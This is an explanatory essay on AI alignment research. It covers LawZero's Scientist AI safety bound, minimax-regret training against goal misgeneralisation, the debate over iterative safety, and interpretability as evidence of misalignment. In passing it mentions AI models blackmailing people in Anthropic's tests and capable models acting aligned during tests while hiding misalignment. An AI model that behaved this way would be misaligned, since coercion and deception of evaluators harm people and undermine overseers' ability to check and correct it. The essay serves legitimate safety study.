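*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) proposed a more ambitious design, Scientist AI, which the nonprofit LawZero is developing. In *The Scientist AI*, LawZero's Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues (2026) describe agency as a combination of intelligence, goals and the means to act. The design aims for high intelligence while limiting the other two. In July 2026, LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* announced a formal argument for the design's safety, which appears in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* by Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026).

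Scientist AI predicts whether statements are true rather than what someone will write next. Before training, an automatic process rewrites the data so that each record is either a fact, such as a measurement or a proven theorem, or a report that somebody made a claim. In the health forum example, Scientist AI would record that a particular user gave the advice on a particular date and separately estimate whether the advice is correct.

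This separation should also make the system less likely to adopt goals from its data. The system treats a threat in the corpus as the fact that someone made a threat, which it then has to explain. Its Explainer proposes possible facts behind each claim, and its Predictor estimates how likely they are. Bengio and colleagues expect true facts to give the best explanations, because one fact can account for many claims by different people. They present this as an assumption that developers would need to test.

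Training also penalises contradictions between the system's probabilities. Suppose a model assigns a bridge a 10% chance of failing. It also estimates a 50% chance that the steel is poor, a 50% chance that the bridge will fail if so, and a 4% chance that it will fail otherwise. The last three probabilities imply a 27% chance of failure, not 10%. *Latent Coherence* (2026) tests whether leading language models avoid such contradictions without this training. Earlier work had found that language models' judgements break even simpler rules of probability. Checking for contradictions is attractive for superintelligence because it doesn't require anyone to know the right answer, though a consistent predictor can still be wrong.

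The safety argument depends on training the Predictor on a fixed dataset, so that training never rewards it for the effects of its predictions on the world. The design treats each published prediction as an action and requires an estimate of what would happen if the system made that prediction. When several forecasts would each come true if published, as in the share price example, ordinary code that people can inspect would choose between them by stated rules. The Predictor would also estimate the harm from releasing each answer, and the system would withhold answers that are too risky.

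Even so, training might by chance produce a predictor that causes a disaster. Bengio and colleagues limit this probability as follows:

$$P(\text{training produces a dangerous predictor}) \le C \times R$$

R is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group of predictors with the same training loss, with each predictor weighted by how likely it would be if developers chose the parameters at random. C is the largest factor by which training can increase that share. If R were one in a trillion and C were 1,000, the probability that training produces a dangerous predictor would be at most one in a billion.

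The formula follows almost directly from these definitions, so the guarantee depends on whether C and R are small. The argument for a small R is that a difficult plan requires many separate errors that all favour it. Suppose a harmful plan must pass 40 safety checks, and a random predictor has a one-half chance of wrongly approving it at each check. If the errors are independent, only about one predictor in a trillion would approve the plan at all 40. But if a single mistaken idea of harm could cause all 40 errors, up to half the predictors might approve it.

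Goal misgeneralisation is a reason to worry about the second case, because a simple wrong rule produces consistent errors in many situations. The researchers reply that training gives no signal favouring a predictor that makes such errors, and that the errors would raise the loss. This is plausible for errors that conflict with the data, but less convincing for a wrong rule that fits the data as well as the correct one, such as a rule that confuses harm with recorded harm.

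The guarantee is also relative to the best conclusions the system could draw from its data and prior assumptions. If the data don't reveal a danger, an ideal predictor may miss it too, and the theorem doesn't cover that failure. It also doesn't cover deliberate misuse, malicious prompts, accidents that need only a few honest mistakes, or agents people build around the Predictor. Bengio and colleagues accept that a network might contain beliefs it can't express in language.

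According to the researchers, carefully selecting ordinary text isn't enough for developers who hope to rely on better pretraining data, because the model would still learn to imitate the people who wrote it. The data would have to be rewritten, and the paper doesn't provide a finished method for doing that. The Predictor is also not supposed to start from an existing language model, though the researchers suggest that fine-tuning one with their method could provide useful early evidence.

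### Training on the worst case

*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) proves a theorem that deals directly with goal misgeneralisation. The theorem concerns reinforcement learning, but the same problem applies to prediction. The paper uses the example of a mouse that searches mazes for cheese. The cheese is usually in the top-left corner, so "go to the corner" works almost as well as "go to the cheese".

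Training normally maximises the average score and stops when that average is close to the best possible. Suppose scores range from 0 to 1, training stops within 0.02 of the best average, and the cheese is in the corner in all but 1% of the training mazes. A mouse that always goes to the corner will average at most 0.01 below the best, so training may produce such a mouse. If the cheese is elsewhere in 90% of mazes after training, and going to the corner lowers the score by more than 0.5 in each of those, the mouse will average more than 0.45 below the best.

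The proposed alternative is to minimise the maximum *regret*, the difference between the best possible score and the agent's score. An adversary chooses the mazes in which the agent's regret is highest, so the corner-seeking mouse would get only mazes with the cheese elsewhere, where the loss is far above 0.02. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that any agent whose maximum regret is within a small ε of the minimum will also score within ε of the best possible average after training, whatever mix of mazes it meets. In their experiments, training on the average score produced goal misgeneralisation. The available methods for reducing maximum regret were more reliable, but they sometimes failed too.

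Cross-entropy loss is also an average, so a serious mistake in a very rare context hardly changes it. A method that minimised the worst error would have to correct that mistake.

However, the theorem assumes that developers can train the agent in situations that separate the two goals, and that they can score it correctly there. It covers every mixture of the mazes the adversary can create, but no other mazes. For a language model, developers would need a correct continuation for any text an adversary might find, and they don't have one for an unprecedented moral problem or a superhuman plan. The theorem is a good reason to search for rare cases that separate the two goals when curating data, but someone must still know the correct answers in those cases.

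### Whether iteration is enough

Some researchers doubt that anyone needs such a guarantee. *No, alignment isn't solved*, from the AI news site Transformer, describes Adrià Garriga-Alonso, who left his job in AI safety because he thought current methods would be enough. He argues that developers can fail many times and learn from each failure, because progress has been smooth and no single model will suddenly become powerful enough to take control. Jan Leike, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, also notes that developers can improve safeguards step by step as their models improve.

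*How Hard a Problem is Alignment?* compares AI safety to nuclear power and aviation, where engineers add many layers of protection and repair weaknesses as they find them, without one proof that covers everything. The post also questions whether controlling a superintelligence requires methods too clever for it to understand, since people can know exactly how evolution shaped their attachment to their families and still be happy with it. But the author estimates that the field has done only 10–20% of the necessary work, and doubts it will finish in time.

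This argument is strong for failures that people can see and repair. For example, the blackmail rate in Anthropic's tests fell a long way once developers could measure it. The argument is weaker for a superintelligent system, because iteration needs visible failures and a chance to try again. Leike himself says that developers are still working "on easy mode", since current models aren't really superhuman. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, expects many methods to stop working once models are far beyond human ability.

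The level of reliability a guarantee provides also matters. Transformer reports that David Dalrymple of the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency has lowered his estimate of the risk of human extinction from AI from 40–50% to 5–8%. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, argues that companies would have to make their systems "millions of times safer" to match what people accept from nuclear reactors. Dividing a 5% risk by five million gives one in 100 million. Iteration might reduce the risk that far, but nobody could confirm it by waiting for failures.

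### What interpretability could add

None of the theorems can show that a particular network is the predictor the theorem describes. Interpretability, the study of what happens inside a network, might supply some evidence that it is. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, Hubinger argues that more capable models can get better at acting aligned during a test, but that they don't clearly get better at not thinking about the test. Interpretability could therefore remain useful even when a model's behaviour no longer shows whether it is aligned.

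He suggests monitoring networks during training and building deliberately misaligned models whose faults only interpretability tools can reveal. Researchers could then measure how often their tools find those faults. The tools would also help developers predict how a training process will generalise, which they will need to do if they can no longer judge the results directly.

The evidence would still be probabilistic. Suppose a network has a 3% chance of being misaligned, which is within Hubinger's range for pretraining alone. Suppose a tool detects 90% of misaligned networks and raises a false alarm for 5% of the others. If it finds nothing, the chance of misalignment falls to about 0.3%. Reaching one in 100 million would take seven such tools, all finding nothing and all making independent errors. If the tools all looked for the same signs of deception, a misaligned network that lacked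 those signs would pass them all.
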